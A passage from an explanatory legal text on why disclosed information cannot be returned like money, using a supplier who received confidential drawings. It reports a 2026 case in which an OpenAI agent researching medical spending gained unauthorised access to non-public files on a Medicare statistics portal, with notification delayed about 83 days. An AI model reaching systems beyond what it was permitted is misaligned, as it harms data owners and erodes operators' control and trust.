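
### What somebody has already learned

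Money is interchangeable, so a refund of 6,000 euros is as good as the original 6,000. Information cannot always be returned in this way, because a person can give back a file and still know its contents. According to the commentary on section 10 of the American Act, a person who received information by mistake may be unable to undo the transaction, because having had access to the information is already a benefit.

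In the example, sending the drawings was part of taking on the supplier, so the supplier did nothing wrong by reading them. Its duty to keep them secret depends mainly on any confidentiality agreement and on whether it should have realised they were confidential. A court can order a recipient not to use or pass on confidential information, which offers more protection than deletion alone. The company should also ask who has seen the drawings and where copies went. If the drawings show an unpatented invention and the supplier had no duty of confidence, the disclosure may already have ruled out a patent in many countries.

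All of this is harder when the owner learns of a disclosure late, as the Australian government did in 2026. On 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, and the agency's staff first noticed the email the next afternoon.

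Almost 83 days passed between the access and the email, at least 29 of them after OpenAI had its own record of the incident. The agency's systems had not detected the access either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine the failure to detect the access. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to the company's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent did reach aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files.

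The agent had no approval for the government to revoke, and revoking one in September would not have affected what the agent had read in June. For those 83 days, the agency had no reason to look for copies, preserve its logs or close its security gap. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the case with a test at the UK AI Security Institute, where monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system and staff contained the incident within an hour.

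The purchasing company finds its error the same day, when perhaps only one person at the supplier has opened the email. After 83 days, the supplier might have sent the drawings to subcontractors and made tools from them. Deleting the original email would then remove only the first copy.
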